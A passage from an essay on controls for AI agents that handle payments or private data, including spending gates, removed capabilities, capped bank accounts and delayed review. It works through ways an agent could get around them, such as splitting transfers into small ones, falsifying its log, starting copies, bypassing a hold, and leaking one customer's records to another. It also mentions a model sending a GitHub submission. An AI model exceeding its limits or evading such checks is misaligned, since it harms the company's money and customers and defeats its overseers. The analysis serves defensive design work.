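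The same division applies to stateful gates. "The agent may send at most $5,000" is a precise rule about recorded amounts, so the company can examine each premise behind it. "The agent must not gradually manipulate the user" has no equally precise form. A gate can estimate manipulation from the conversation, but proving that the gate works as designed wouldn't show that its estimate is right.

### Controls that need no history

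A company can avoid several of the premises by limiting what the agent can do, most simply by removing a capability. If the agent can draft payments but can't send them, it doesn't matter how many sessions, accounts or copies it uses. A commenter on Dickson's essay similarly argues that proving a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens is a much narrower problem than predicting the effects of any DNA on a human body. Someone must still choose the right capability to remove and close every other route to it, and the company loses any useful work that depended on it.

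Narrower permissions still require some of that work. The company could put $5,000 in a separate bank account with no overdraft and let its agents pay only from there. The bank's balance replaces the monitor's running total. Even if an agent falsifies its log or starts a hundred copies, the agents can't spend more than the account contains. But if the company refills the account every morning, the agents can spend $5,000 a day, and the person who approves the refills has to look at past payments to notice a problem.

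Delaying irreversible actions gives a person time to cancel them. Suppose the company holds every payment for a day and an accountant reviews the waiting payments each morning. The accountant would notice thirty transfers of $900 if the agent requested them all on Monday, but if it requested one a day, the accountant would see a single ordinary payment each morning. A delay can therefore replace tracking the agent's history only when the harm builds up before the delay ends.

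The table compares these controls for an agent that tries to send thirty transfers of $900.

| Control | All thirty in one day | One a day for thirty days | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 budget that never resets | $4,500 leaves | $4,500 leaves | The gate must keep an accurate total |
| No ability to pay | $0 | $0 | A person must send every payment |
| Separate account holding $5,000, never refilled | $4,500 | $4,500 | Later bills go unpaid |
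| One-day delay with a daily review | $0 if the accountant notices | $27,000 if each payment looks normal | Every payment arrives a day late |

These controls still depend on the agent being unable to bypass them. A one-hour hold on outside posts could have given someone time to cancel the GitHub submission, but only if the model had sent it through the system that imposed the hold.

They are also less useful when an agent needs two powers that are dangerous only in combination. A customer-service agent has to read private records and send emails, so taking away either power would stop it from working. The company could let the agent email only the customer whose record it has open. This rule needs no history if the agent handles one customer at a time and keeps no information between customers. If it does keep information, an email to the right person can still contain someone else's details,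 so the gate has to track which records the agent has read.
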